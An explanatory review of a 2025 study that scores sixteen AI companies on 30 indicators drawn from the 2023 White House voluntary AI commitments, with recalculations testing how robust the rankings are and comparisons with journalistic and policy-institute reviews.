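# Scoring AI companies on their 2023 White House voluntary commitments

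## The eight commitments and how the study scores them

The White House voluntary commitments on AI are eight promises about safety, security and public trust that sixteen technology companies made to the Biden administration between July 2023 and July 2024. For example, the companies agreed to test AI models before release and to guard them against theft. No law required these promises. The administration presented them as a first step while it worked on binding rules, but it did not set up a way to check whether the companies kept them. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check from the outside in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no tests and scored each company on what it had made public by the end of 2024.

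Jennifer Wang of Brown University, Kayla Huang of Harvard, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford wrote the study. They posted the full version on the preprint server arXiv in August 2025, and a shorter version appeared that October in the proceedings of AIES, an academic conference on AI, ethics and society. The full version is better for checking the scores because it gives the criterion for every test and a written reason for every score.

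### What the companies promised

Seven companies signed on 21 July 2023: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, the ChatGPT maker OpenAI, and two startups, Anthropic and Inflection. Eight more followed on 12 September, which the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists as Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. These are quite different businesses, with Nvidia best known for chips, Palantir for data-analysis software, and Scale AI for preparing data and testing other companies' models. Apple signed last, on 26 July 2024, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

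The White House's short document *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) gives the wording that the first seven companies accepted and groups the commitments under three headings.

Two of the commitments come under safety. In the first, the companies promise to have both their own staff and independent experts red-team their models, which means deliberately trying to make a model behave harmfully or fail. They are to give "significant attention" to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; hacking; what happens when a model uses tools or controls physical systems; whether a model can copy itself; and societal harms such as discrimination. In the second, they promise to work toward sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, and to set up or join a forum for developing common safety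 standards.

Security also has two commitments. One is to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so the companies promise to store them securely, limit access to people whose job requires it, and run a programme for detecting insider threats. The other is to encourage outsiders to report flaws. A company can offer bounties, contests or prizes, or add its AI systems to an existing bug bounty, which pays people who report flaws.

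The remaining four fall under trust. Companies will develop ways of showing that audio or visual content, but not text, came from AI, using watermarks or provenance data attached to the file. They will also develop tools for checking whether their own system made a given item. They will publish a report for each significant new model, covering its capabilities, limitations, suitable and unsuitable uses, and safety test results. They will prioritise research on societal risks, including bias and privacy. Finally, they will develop advanced AI to help with "society's greatest challenges" and support education about AI for students, workers and citizens. The White House's examples of these challenges are climate change, early cancer detection and cyber threats.

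Some of these promises are much more specific than others. An outsider can look for a published report and see whether it contains test results, but it is much harder to say what would count as failing to "prioritize" research or advance privacy "generally".

### Scope, duration and enforcement

Where a commitment mentions particular models, the July text applies only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Read literally, this excluded every model already on the market, including GPT-4, and any later model that was not more powerful than the best of them. Inflection could have released a new chatbot weaker than GPT-4 without red-teaming it and still kept its commitments. The White House also did not say whether "current" meant July 2023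 or the day of each new release, in which case the commitments would only ever cover models more powerful than all those before them.

The threshold changed for the September group. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the model-specific promises cover any model more powerful than the best one the signing company has already produced. This threshold is much broader for a company well behind the frontier, since it covers every model that beats the company's previous best. The same text is looser elsewhere. It recognises that companies have different responsibilities depending on their role in building AI systems, and it calls for attention to the five red-teaming areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", a qualifier absent from the July commitments. The 2024 announcement that Apple had joined "the voluntary commitments" does not specify which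 version.

In both versions, which set no end date, the companies "intend" the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force.

The White House also set up no monitoring, named no auditor, set no deadlines and attached no penalty for falling short. On the day the commitments were announced, the Associated Press' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden’s AI safeguards* (2023) noted that some of them called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Michael Depp, a researcher at the think tank CNAS (2023), complained that the administration's activity on AI risk had so far been mostly nonbinding statements and voluntary frameworks, and that going further would take an act of Congress. The law firm DWT's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven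 Leading Companies* (2023) was slightly more favorable, crediting the commitments with "some measure of accountability" until binding rules arrived.

Kelley Drye's *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, published shortly after the July announcement, sets out one possible legal route to enforcement. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against a company that breaks a public promise to consumers. It has done so when companies falsely claimed to follow voluntary privacy schemes, such as the old US-EU arrangements for transferring personal data. The same logic could apply to the AI commitments, because senior people from the seven companies publicly affirmed them at the White House and several companies repeated them on their websites. The law firm conceded that the wording leaves "wiggle room", but thought at least the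 promises on testing and reporting capabilities were specific enough to act on.

To enforce a commitment, the FTC would need to know that a company had not done the testing it promised, and apart from the public reports, the commitments don't require a company to provide evidence of what it did. An outside scorer has the same problem and no power to demand documents.

### From eight promises to 30 tests

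Wang and colleagues began by cutting the text into pieces. They took individual phrases from the commitments and made each one an indicator, a yes-or-no test with its own written criterion. The commitments yield between two and seven indicators each:

| Commitment | Indicators | What a company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | Internal red-teaming; external red-teaming; coverage of all the listed risk areas |
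| Information sharing | 4 | Non-public sharing with companies; the same with government; membership of a safety forum; a forum that circulates sensitive risk information |
| Model weight security | 3 | Security controls around the weights; insider threat detection; access only for staff who need it |
| Third-party reporting | 2 | A bounty, contest or prize; AI systems included in an existing bug bounty |
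| Content provenance | 4 | Marks on audio; marks on visual content; a detection tool; work on shared standards |
| Public reporting | 7 | Capabilities; limitations; appropriate uses; inappropriate uses; safety evaluations; societal risks; results of adversarial testing |
| Societal risk research | 4 | An empowered trust and safety team; safety research; privacy; child protection |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | Research on major problems; education and training; public understanding of AI |

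A company's overall score is the percentage of the 30 indicators it satisfies. Each indicator has equal weight, so commitments with more indicators count for more. Public reporting makes up 23% of the total and third-party reporting under 7%, only because the White House listed more separate items in its paragraph on public reporting.

Turning the commitments into indicators also changes their meaning in places. The White House asked companies to offer bounties *or* to include AI in an existing bug bounty. The study scores these as two separate indicators, so a company that keeps its promise by one route can get half marks. In the original, a forum for sharing information "can" pass on information about emerging risks, which is permission more than obligation, but the rubric awards a point for it. The criterion for red-teaming coverage uses the July list of risk areas without the "where relevant"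 that the September companies agreed to. It is also all-or-nothing, so a company that documents four of the five areas gets the same 0 as one that documents none.

Elsewhere the commitments are too imprecise to score as written, so the study adds its own criteria. To get credit for reporting safety evaluations, a company must publish tests for severe dangers, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, and not only for rude or biased output. General cloud security earns no credit under the model weights commitment; the controls must protect the weights specifically. Information sharing must involve something the public does not already know, and its main purpose must be safety, which rules out ordinary commercial partnerships. Senate testimony does not count because the company did not initiate it and it is not ongoing. These criteria are reasonable, but a company reading the commitments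 in 2023 could not have known it would be held to them.

The study relies on what companies had disclosed publicly by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, policy pages and blog posts, though a few points rest on outside pages, like the government's membership list for a safety consortium. The researchers searched by hand and supplemented this with a scripted search through Perplexity, an AI search service. They chose Perplexity after trying similar tools from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google because it was the best at finding new relevant documents. They have published the scripts and the sources they collected.

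Many indicators make sense only for a particular model, and large companies have dozens of models. For these indicators, the authors judged one flagship model per company, the one they considered most prominent or capable, or a product if the company does not generally build models. None of the 30 criteria covers whether the flagship was powerful enough to fall within the scope clause, so the study in effect holds every company to the commitments, whether or not their wording does.

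Two of the four authors independently scored each of the 16 companies on all 30 indicators, giving a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 company-indicator pairs, and all four authors discussed the rest until they settled on a final score. A company also receives the point for any indicator that does not apply to it. For example, a company whose flagship model produces only text gets full marks for watermarking audio and images. The totals do not distinguish these default points from points for things the company actually did.

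A score of 0 means that the scorers did not find sufficient public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. This matters for model weights, because a careful company has good reason to keep quiet about how it protects them. Inflection's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) describes restrictions on access to data and code, says that the company cannot disclose all its measures for security reasons, and calls them competitive with the best in the field. Inflection gets 0 for limiting access to weights because the restrictions it describes cover data and code, not weights. The score cannot show whether Inflection's weights were well protected, and it is not designed to.

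A company could score a 1 while also doing something that worked against the commitment, because the authors gave credit for constructive steps that met what they considered a minimum standard.

### One promise, scored

The seventh commitment contains the words "Companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". In the technology industry, these teams handle abuse of a product, from fraud and harassment to people using a chatbot to cause harm. The White House did not define the term or explain what empowering them would involve.

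Wang and colleagues split the phrase into two requirements. The company must explicitly identify a trust and safety team, and its documents must indicate that the team has adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. (The body of the study has "and/or" between resources and authority; the detailed criterion in the appendix has a plain "and", which is harder to meet.)

Google passes because its trust and safety team carries out ethics reviews and impact assessments before products launch, which gives the team some authority, at least on paper.

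Inflection passes based on the same safety policy, dated October 2023. The company describes an in-house team that monitors its platform around the clock and is authorised to block malicious users. Inflection's description goes further than the study's short justification suggests: the team is "not beholden to a product or technical team", and its decisions may force the company to delay a launch or scrap a feature. This is a very clear description of an empowered team, but it is the company's own account, written fourteen months before the scoring date. The criterion does not require evidence that the team ever used these powers or still had them at the end of 2024.

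OpenAI scores 0. It had formed a Safety and Security Committee, but it fails the first requirement because the study found no relevant mention of a trust and safety team. Anthropic also scores 0. It describes accelerating safety work as a key goal of the whole company, but the study found no evidence that it empowers its trust and safety team in particular.

The OpenAI decision is the more debatable of the two. The authors accepted Inflection's group even though Inflection calls it a "safety team", not a trust and safety team. They could fairly reply that a committee is not a team of staff who handle abuse from day to day. But neither 0 shows that OpenAI or Anthropic lacked such staff or kept them weak. Inflection got the point for publishing a few paragraphs about what its safety team was allowed to do.

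## What the scoring found

No company met all 30 indicators. OpenAI met the most, with 25, while Apple met only 4. Wang and colleagues report a mean of 53.3%, or 16 indicators, and a median of 50%. The points below come from their score sheet, which differs from the study's text in the scores for Palantir and Scale AI. The last column shows which companies were members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced AI models, at the end of 2024.

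| Company | Points out of 30 | Score | Signed | Forum member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 25 | 83.3% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Anthropic | 24 | 80.0% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Google | 23 | 76.7% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Microsoft | 22 | 73.3% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Amazon | 20 | 66.7% | July 2023 | Yes |
| Meta | 20 | 66.7% | July 2023 | Yes |
| IBM | 16 | 53.3% | September 2023 | No |
| Nvidia | 15 | 50.0% | September 2023 | No |
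| Salesforce | 15 | 50.0% | September 2023 | No |
| Palantir | 14 | 46.7% | September 2023 | No |
| Cohere | 13 | 43.3% | September 2023 | No |
| Scale AI | 12 | 40.0% | September 2023 | No |
| Adobe | 11 | 36.7% | September 2023 | No |
| Inflection | 11 | 36.7% | July 2023 | No |
| Stability AI | 11 | 36.7% | September 2023 | No |
| Apple | 4 | 13.3% | July 2024 | No |

A four-point gap separates the top six companies from the rest, with Amazon and Meta just above it and IBM just below. Nine of the companies below the gap are within five points of each other, so their order means little. Changing one or two scoring decisions would move Cohere or Scale AI several places.

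The five indicators OpenAI misses are insider threat detection, reporting limitations, reporting appropriate uses, an empowered trust and safety team, and helping citizens understand AI. The two reporting failures are surprising because OpenAI published so much about its flagship, the reasoning model o1. The system card, a safety report released with the model, covers several safety challenges, but the scorers wanted a comprehensive description of o1's limitations. OpenAI's usage policies list what people may not do with its models but don't explain what the models are suited to. Twelve of the 16 companies get the point for limitations, some of them for disclosing little. Cohere, for example, passed because its model card specifies which languages the model supports.

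Anthropic, one point behind, has full marks on five of the eight commitments, although it gets one of them, provenance, by default. Five of its six misses are in the last two commitments, on societal risk research and society's greatest challenges, and it scores zero on the last. Its courses, for example, earn no points there because they teach people to use its Claude models and don't target students or workers in general.

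Apple earned its four points for belonging to a government-run safety consortium, reporting what its models can do, publishing AI safety research and working on privacy. It signed only five months before the scoring date, so it had much less time than the others to build a public record. Still, Apple had already published a technical report on its models. The report describes red-teaming by staff and outsiders, but not which risks they looked for or what they found, so Apple got none of the points that depend on red-teaming.

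### Results by commitment

The companies did far better on some commitments than on others. Wang and colleagues published the averages in the first column of figures below. The other two columns are new counts from their score sheet.

| Commitment | All 16 | Six Forum members | Other ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content provenance | 92.2% | 100.0% | 87.5% |
| Public reporting | 64.3% | 81.0% | 54.3% |
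| Societal risk research | 54.7% | 75.0% | 42.5% |
| Information sharing | 53.1% | 83.3% | 35.0% |
| Red-teaming | 35.4% | 66.7% | 16.7% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 35.4% | 50.0% | 26.7% |
| Third-party reporting | 34.4% | 75.0% | 10.0% |
| Model weight security | 22.9% | 44.4% | 10.0% |

Default points push up the average for provenance, because half the companies don't make audio or image generators. But the eight that do make them average about 84%, higher than the overall average for any other commitment. A shared technical standard probably helps. Six of the eight sit on the steering committee of C2PA, an industry coalition whose standard attaches a record of origin to an image, sound or video file. Google has also built its own watermark, SynthID. Stability AI misses only the audio point. Apple gets 0 for the whole commitment. It intended to label AI-generated images in their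 metadata, but the scorers found no evidence that it had done so.

The average for public reporting combines high scores on capabilities, limitations and uses with low scores on risks and safety testing. All 16 companies report their model's capabilities, which also helps market it, and 15 publish a list of inappropriate uses, often in a usage policy or terms of service. Twelve report limitations, and twelve report appropriate uses. Seven discuss societal risks such as bias, five publish safety evaluations that cover severe dangers, and five publish the results of adversarial testing. The average is 86% for the first four indicators and 35% for the last three.

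Some of the companies that failed came close to passing. Google, Amazon and Meta each describe adversarial testing of their flagship models but leave out the results. Microsoft, IBM and Nvidia publish safety evaluations, but none on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The public can usually find out what a model is for, but much less often how it performed in adversarial testing.

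On societal risk research, most companies got the points for safety research (12), protecting children (11) and privacy (10), but only Google and Inflection got the point for trust and safety teams. The other three points were fairly easy to get. Companies usually got the point for protecting children by working with Thorn, a nonprofit that fights child sexual abuse, or with the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Meta got it for partnerships with both, even though, according to the study, the end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

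Information sharing averages 53%, but its four indicators range from 12.5% to 100%. All 16 companies get the point for joining a safety forum because it requires only membership, and they all belong to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, a group set up under the government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Only OpenAI and Anthropic get the point for sharing non-public information with government. They earned it through the August 2024 agreements announced in NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, which give the institute access to new models before and after release. This result is now out of date. In May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the institute's successor reached similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Google and Microsoft would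 probably get the point today. (xAI never signed the 2023 commitments.)

Red-teaming has a low average score even though most of the companies do some of it. Salesforce reports 19 internal exercises but gets 0 for internal red-teaming because it does not show that they covered misuse, societal risks and national security. Adobe, Apple, IBM and Inflection lose the same point for similar reasons. On external red-teaming, Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI pass only because they took part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, a public event in 2023. Salesforce ran two external exercises of its own but gets nothing because it gives too little detail about them, which is strange if the aim is to find out who tests their models.

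Only Anthropic and OpenAI received the point for red-teaming every risk area in the commitments. Google covered a broad range of them but not tool use, and Microsoft's testing framework left out self-replication.

On society's greatest challenges, nine companies support research into major problems and eight support AI education or training. None gets the point for helping citizens understand AI, the only indicator that no company meets. Microsoft and OpenAI did launch a $2 million fund for AI education among voters and vulnerable communities, but the scorers rejected it because it is described as improving understanding of AI's capabilities, but not of its nature, limitations and impact. The White House did list all four of these. Even so, giving an AI literacy fund the same score as no effort at all is very strict, and this explains at least part of the zero.

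Companies score slightly lower overall on third-party reporting. Seven include AI in an existing bug bounty, four have set up a bounty or contest specifically for AI, and eight do neither. The White House asked for only one of the two, so half of the companies offer what they promised. Salesforce is counted among the eight because it does not specify that its bug bounty covers its AI systems. Wang and colleagues find the low scores surprising, because a company with a bounty has a strong incentive to advertise it. For the same reason, a 0 here is better evidence than usual that the company had no such scheme.

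Model weight security has the lowest average score of any commitment, whether measured by the score sheet's figure of 22.9% or the abstract's 17%. Ten companies get 0. Palantir has all three points, but only by default, so the real leaders are Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI with two each. Anthropic is the only company that documents an insider threat programme. IBM and Nvidia sell related security services to clients but don't clearly state that they use them to protect their own models.

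Nondisclosure is much easier to excuse for these measures than for bug bounties. But the paper points out that at least one company documents each of the three measures, so the others could probably disclose more without revealing anything sensitive. This seems right for disclosing merely that an insider threat programme exists, since a thief would learn very little from that.

### Forum members and early signatories

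Wang and colleagues point out that Forum members average 74.4% and the other companies 40.7%, and that every member scored higher than every non-member. They also note that companies that signed in July 2023 average 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September.

These are almost the same comparison, because six of the seven July signatories are the Forum members and every later signatory is outside the Forum. Only Inflection, which signed in July but never joined the Forum, could help separate the two effects. It scores 36.7%, below the September average and level with the two lowest companies in that group. One company can't settle the matter, but its score doesn't support the idea that signing early made a difference by itself.

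Extra time is not a good explanation either, because the two groups signed less than two months apart and both had more than 15 months before the scoring date. The authors think a more likely explanation is that the first group's business practices fit the commitments better.

Forum membership also directly earns each of the six members two points, one for sharing information with other companies and one for belonging to a forum that circulates sensitive information about risks. There was little evidence for these points at the end of 2024. When Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, the Frontier Model Forum stated that its members "share lessons learned". But the members signed a formal agreement on sharing threats and vulnerabilities only in March 2025, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing*. Its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes the preceding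 year mostly as legal and preparatory work, along with some early briefings on material that members had published, which the study would not count.

The members later shared such information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, from 2026, mentions security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. The two indicators explain little of the gap. With both dropped for all 16 companies, the Forum members average 72.6% and the others 42.1%, so the difference falls from about 34 percentage points to 30.

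The Forum's entry requirements are a bigger problem for crediting it with its members' behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires a company to publicly disclose guidelines for evaluating and reducing risks, have a process for reviewing the safety of its models, and show that it supports safety research, including third-party evaluations. A company that meets these conditions has already done much of what the study rewards. Amazon and Meta had been members for only seven months at the scoring date, yet they scored well above every company outside the Forum. Membership may also have helped, since the Forum publishes technical reports intended partly to help companies meet voluntary commitments. Measuring that effect would require scores from before the companies joined, and the study covers only one date.

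What the companies make probably explains the gap better than how rich they are. Apple and Nvidia are among the richest companies in the world, and neither scores above 50%. Four of the five models that the July text named as examples came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The gap between Forum members and the rest is widest on third-party reporting and next widest on red-teaming. It makes sense to test a model like o1 or Claude for weapons development and self-replication. Those risks have little to do with Adobe's flagship, the image generator Firefly, but Adobe still loses the point for not testing for them.

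## How far the scores can be trusted

### What a zero means

Only 40 of the score sheet's 224 zeros fall under the sixth commitment, on public reporting, the only one that required companies to publish anything. A company could have kept the promises scored in the other 184 without telling the public.

Wang and colleagues accept this, and add that a company may have no right to publish what it shared with a government or another company. They still think it fair to score disclosure, because the promises were public and prominent and the companies say they favour transparency. They also ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so that each company controlled its own score. They point to companies that already document their security measures.

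This is a good argument for asking companies to disclose more, but a zero still isn't evidence of a broken promise. Asking the companies directly would have helped. For its own review, the Brennan Center for Justice (2025), a policy institute at New York University, wrote to Amazon asking for a statement on the company's progress toward the White House commitments. Wang and colleagues describe no such step in gathering their evidence. A reply would still be the company's own account, but it could at least show whether the company does something it hasn't published or doesn't do it at all.

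The ranking looks different on public reporting, where silence is a failure. Anthropic has all seven points, Amazon, Google, IBM and Nvidia have six, and OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Cohere have five. IBM and Nvidia, which are outside the Frontier Model Forum, therefore beat three of its members on the commitment that outsiders can check best. Members still have the higher average, but the two groups don't split cleanly as they do in the overall ranking. Even here a zero can be defensible, because the White House asked for results on dangerous capabilities only to the extent that publishing them is responsible.

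Some zeros come from a disagreement about what a company promised. Meta says it fulfilled the information-sharing commitment by publishing material on its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues credited that material under public reporting and required information sharing to go beyond what is public. Their reading makes sense, since otherwise one document would satisfy two commitments. But the White House's wording doesn't explicitly require the information to be confidential, which leaves room for Meta's reading.

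### Points for promises that don't apply

Eight companies received all four provenance points by default: Anthropic, Cohere, IBM, Inflection, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce and Scale AI. The scorers looked only at these companies' flagship models, but the commitment covers any publicly available system within its scope. For some other companies, the scorers looked beyond the flagship. Microsoft, whose flagship Phi-4 is a text model, earned its provenance points for marking images and speech from other products.

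Anthropic doesn't make images, so it would be fairer to leave the four watermarking indicators out of its total than to score them as zeros. It would then have 20 points out of 26, or 76.9%, about level with Google at 76.7%.

Palantir is the odder case. It also gets all three points for model weight security, because it is "not a frontier model developer to our knowledge". Scale AI gets none, although Wang and colleagues judged both companies on a product, which they did only for companies that generally don't build models. Scale AI has adapted Meta's Llama model for military use, so it may have weights of its own to protect, but the scorers don't mention this in their written reasons, only that they found no relevant evidence. They also apply "frontier" unevenly. Salesforce gets zero for protecting its flagship, a seven-billion-parameter model that was hardly at the frontier in late 2024.

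Removing all the default points from both the points earned and the possible total lowers Palantir's score from 46.7% to 30.4% and its rank from tenth to fourteenth. The mean for all 16 companies falls from 53.3% to about 49%. The gap between Forum members and the rest widens from 34 percentage points to 40, because seven of the eight companies with default points are outside the Forum.

### Numbers that don't match

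The treatment of Palantir also explains most of the contradictions in the published figures. If Palantir gets zero points for weight security, the 16 companies have 8 of 48 possible points (16.7%), and eleven companies have none. If it gets the full three, they have 11 of 48 (22.9%), and ten companies have none. Wang and colleagues mix the two versions in the published conference paper. They report 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the results, where they still count eleven companies at zero and say that none has full marks. They also give Palantir's overall score as 36.7%, which is correct only without the three default points.

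The overall average appears as 52%, 53.3% and 54%. Wang and colleagues revised the full paper in September 2025, and they seem to have changed some scores without updating every figure. The 52% fits a tally of 251 points out of 480, while the score sheet has 256, which gives 53.3%. Three of the five extra points are Palantir's. One is Salesforce's, for membership of the AI Alliance, a group of technology companies and researchers. The other is Scale AI's, which has 12 points on the score sheet but 11 in the table of written reasons.

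Scale AI's extra point is probably a mistake. The conference paper counts nine companies as sharing information with other companies, but the written reasons support only eight. Under those reasons, Scale AI's partnerships don't count because they are commercial. The 54% in the conference paper's abstract matches neither count. The abstract by Wang and colleagues on the conference's website still gives 52%.

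One version of the full paper has a larger error. Its text gives Anthropic and Microsoft 83.3% and Google 80%, but the underlying scores are 80% for Anthropic, 73.3% for Microsoft and 76.7% for Google. The Forum average of 74.4% in the same passage is correct only with the lower figures. These errors don't change the broad picture, but it is safer to quote a company's score from the score sheet and check it against the written reasons.

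### One promise counted twice

Wang and colleagues score the two ways of meeting the bounty commitment separately, although the White House asked for only one. They describe each indicator as a verbatim excerpt, but for the second option they quote "They commit to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". This omits the "or" before "to include", which makes the option look like a requirement.

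Google added generative AI to its existing bug bounty programme and lost a point for not setting up a new one. Inflection set up a new bounty and lost a point because it "did not have an existing bug bounty". That indicator doesn't apply to Inflection, and elsewhere in the study a company would get a default point in such a case. OpenAI got both points from a single announcement.

If either route counts as enough, the score for third-party reporting rises from 34.4% to 50%, and it is no longer among the three lowest-scoring commitments. The result is still poor, since half of the companies showed no bounty covering AI. But Wang and colleagues name it in their conclusion as one of two particularly weak areas, and that finding depends on counting the promise twice. Merging the two indicators also ties Google with Anthropic at 79.3%.

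The ranking also depends on how the indicators are weighted. The obvious alternative to counting all 30 indicators equally is to average each company's results within each commitment and then weight the eight commitments equally. Wang and colleagues also report these averages. By this method, Microsoft (74%) comes out ahead of Google (72%), and Meta passes Amazon.

Weighting the commitments equally isn't neutral either, because it makes each bounty indicator worth 6.25% of the total and each public reporting indicator only 1.8%. Palantir's three default points for weight security become worth 12.5 percentage points, which lifts it almost level with IBM, the highest-scoring company outside the Forum. The White House never ranked its commitments by importance, so there is no correct set of weights, and a ranking that changes with the weights isn't a firm finding.

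### How much depended on judgement

The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%) before discussion, which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. But two people who score yes or no will often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this.

Suppose each scorer gave points at random, at the rate found in the final scores, 53.3%. Both would give a point 28.4% of the time and both would give a zero 21.8% of the time, so they would agree on 50.2% of the scores by chance. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

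(0.756 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51

The scorers' agreement was therefore about halfway between chance and perfect. On a commonly used scale this is "moderate", and "substantial" starts above 0.6. The calculation assumes that both scorers gave points at the final rate, but the result isn't very sensitive to this. If both had given points 40% or 60% of the time, kappa would be 0.49. The default points for provenance raise kappa slightly, since they needed little judgement. If the scorers agreed on all 32 of them, kappa for the remaining scores is about 0.48.

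Kappa measures agreement only in the first round of scoring. The authors then tightened the criteria as they settled the 117 disagreements, which should have made the final scores more consistent. They attribute the disagreements mainly to the vague wording of the commitments and to differences in how much detail each company published. They also released their reasons so that others could score the companies differently. Still, the scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company, and many companies are only one or two points apart.

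The written reasons also contain similar cases with different results:

- **Bounties.** Cohere has an invite-only bug bounty and gets zero because it published too little about how the scheme works. Anthropic's bounty was also invite-only, and Inflection's was a closed pilot, but both companies get the point. Anthropic at least published a separate announcement about its scheme. Inflection's pass is harder to square with Cohere's zero.
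- **Access to weights.** The criterion requires access controls that are specific to model weights. Cohere limits "cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools" to employees who need them, and gets zero because these are not weights. Google gets the point for a general policy of limiting access to staff with a business need. By the standard applied to Cohere, Google should lose it, which would put it level with Microsoft at 22 points.
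- **Societal risks.** Meta gets zero because it reports tests on weapons, hacking and child safety but not on fairness or bias. OpenAI gets the point for assessing weapons risks and the effects on different occupations. OpenAI may deserve the point on other grounds, but the stated reason does not mention fairness or bias either.

Anthropic also scores higher than Google on the coverage of its red-teaming, but the problem here is the scorers' choice of models. They judged Anthropic on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, but Google on Gemini 1.0, released in December 2023. By the end of 2024, Google had released Gemini 1.5 and an early version of Gemini 2.0, so Gemini 1.0 was probably no longer its flagship.

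Scoring a model newer than Gemini 1.0 could have raised or lowered Google's score, depending on what Google had published about it. The scorers also used documents about Gemma, Google's separate family of open models, to score the company's reporting of appropriate and inappropriate uses.

### Whether the promises changed anything

Even perfectly consistent scores could not show that the commitments changed how companies behaved. The study has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison with developers that never signed, such as xAI or the French company Mistral. The scripted search covered what each company had done since the beginning of 2023, more than six months before anyone signed.

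Some of the evidence is older still. Salesforce's point for protecting children rests on a 2019 announcement of an industry task force. Meta's two points for work on climate change and AI education rest on pages dated 2022. These programmes may well have continued, and a company can keep a promise by continuing existing work, but the White House cannot take credit for work that started before it asked for the commitments.

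Wang and colleagues don't claim that the scores show what the commitments changed. They recommend that companies publish a report about six months after making a commitment, partly to clarify what the companies would have done anyway. A stronger test would apply the same 30 indicators to what the companies had published by June 2023, and do the same for a few companies that never signed. This would show the size of any change, though it would still be hard to separate the effect of the promises from the effects of growing public concern about AI and other governments' demands.

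### Which findings hold up

The table compares the original scores with the three recalculations. It includes the six Forum members, as well as IBM, which has the highest score outside the Forum in every column, and Palantir, whose score falls furthest when the default points are removed.

| Company | Score sheet | Without default points | Bounty routes merged | Commitments weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
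| OpenAI | 83.3% | 83.3% | 82.8% | 85.0% |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 76.9% | 79.3% | 77.1% |
| Google | 76.7% | 76.7% | 79.3% | 72.2% |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 73.3% | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 66.7% | 69.0% | 60.7% |
| Meta | 66.7% | 66.7% | 69.0% | 63.1% |
| IBM | 53.3% | 46.2% | 55.2% | 44.0% |
| Palantir | 46.7% | 30.4% | 48.3% | 43.9% |

OpenAI stays first and Apple stays last under every version of the scoring, and no company ever gets full marks. The order of Anthropic, Google and Microsoft is much less secure. Removing the default points and merging the bounty routes at the same time puts Google second, with 79.3% to Anthropic's 76.0%. If Google then loses the doubtful point for access to weights, it drops to 75.9% and Anthropic is ahead again. It makes more sense to treat these three as a group than to rank them.

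The gap between the Forum members and everyone else is more reliable. The lowest-scoring member leads IBM by at least 13 percentage points in every column. Meta's position is the least secure, because it got two points for Forum membership and two from the 2022 pages. If those two pages are excluded and the two Forum-related indicators are dropped for every company, Meta scores 16 out of 28 and IBM scores 15. A few changes like this would not erase the difference between the group averages, but they might mean that some members no longer outscore every outsider.

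Model weight security ranks last regardless of how Palantir is treated. Even if Scale AI received the same three default points, the average would be 29.2%, below every other commitment. The scores support the conclusion that companies published very little about how they protect their weights, but not that they protected them badly.

Provenance keeps the highest average even without its default points. Within public reporting, companies described their models' capabilities far more often than their safety test results, and this finding doesn't depend on default points, bounties or weights. Public reporting is the only commitment that required publication, so the missing test results are the study's best evidence that companies left part of a promise unfulfilled, at least where their models were powerful enough for the promise to apply.

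## Other evidence on company promises, up to the 2026 White House accord

The study used only what companies had chosen to publish. Journalists and a policy institute instead questioned the companies, and their results are a useful check on the scores.

### Asking the companies

For the first anniversary of the commitments, in July 2024, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories how they had addressed each promise. All but Inflection replied, and outside researchers commented on the answers. According to Wang and colleagues' summary of her article, she found evidence of red-teaming, watermarking and investment in safety research, but less on information sharing, third-party reporting and public reporting.

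Wang and colleagues write that their findings largely agree with hers. This is true for watermarking but doubtful for the rest. The six companies that replied are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum. The three areas where Heikkilä found less progress are among their better results in the study, with 83% for information sharing, 81% for public reporting and 75% for third-party reporting. They scored 67% for red-teaming, where she did find progress.

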